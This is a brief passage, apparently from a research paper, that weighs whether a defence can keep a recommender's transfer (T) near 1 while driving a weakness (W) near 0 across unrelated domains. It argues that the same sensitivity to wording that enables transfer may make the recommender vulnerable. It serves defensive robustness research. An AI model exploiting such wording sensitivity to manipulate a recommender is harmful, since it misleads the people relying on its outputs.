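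A defence can keep transfer and remove the weakness if T stays close to 1 while W falls close to 0 in several unrelated domains. If every defence that lowers W also lowers T by a similar proportion, the sensitivity to wording that lets the recommender transfer also makes it vulnerable.
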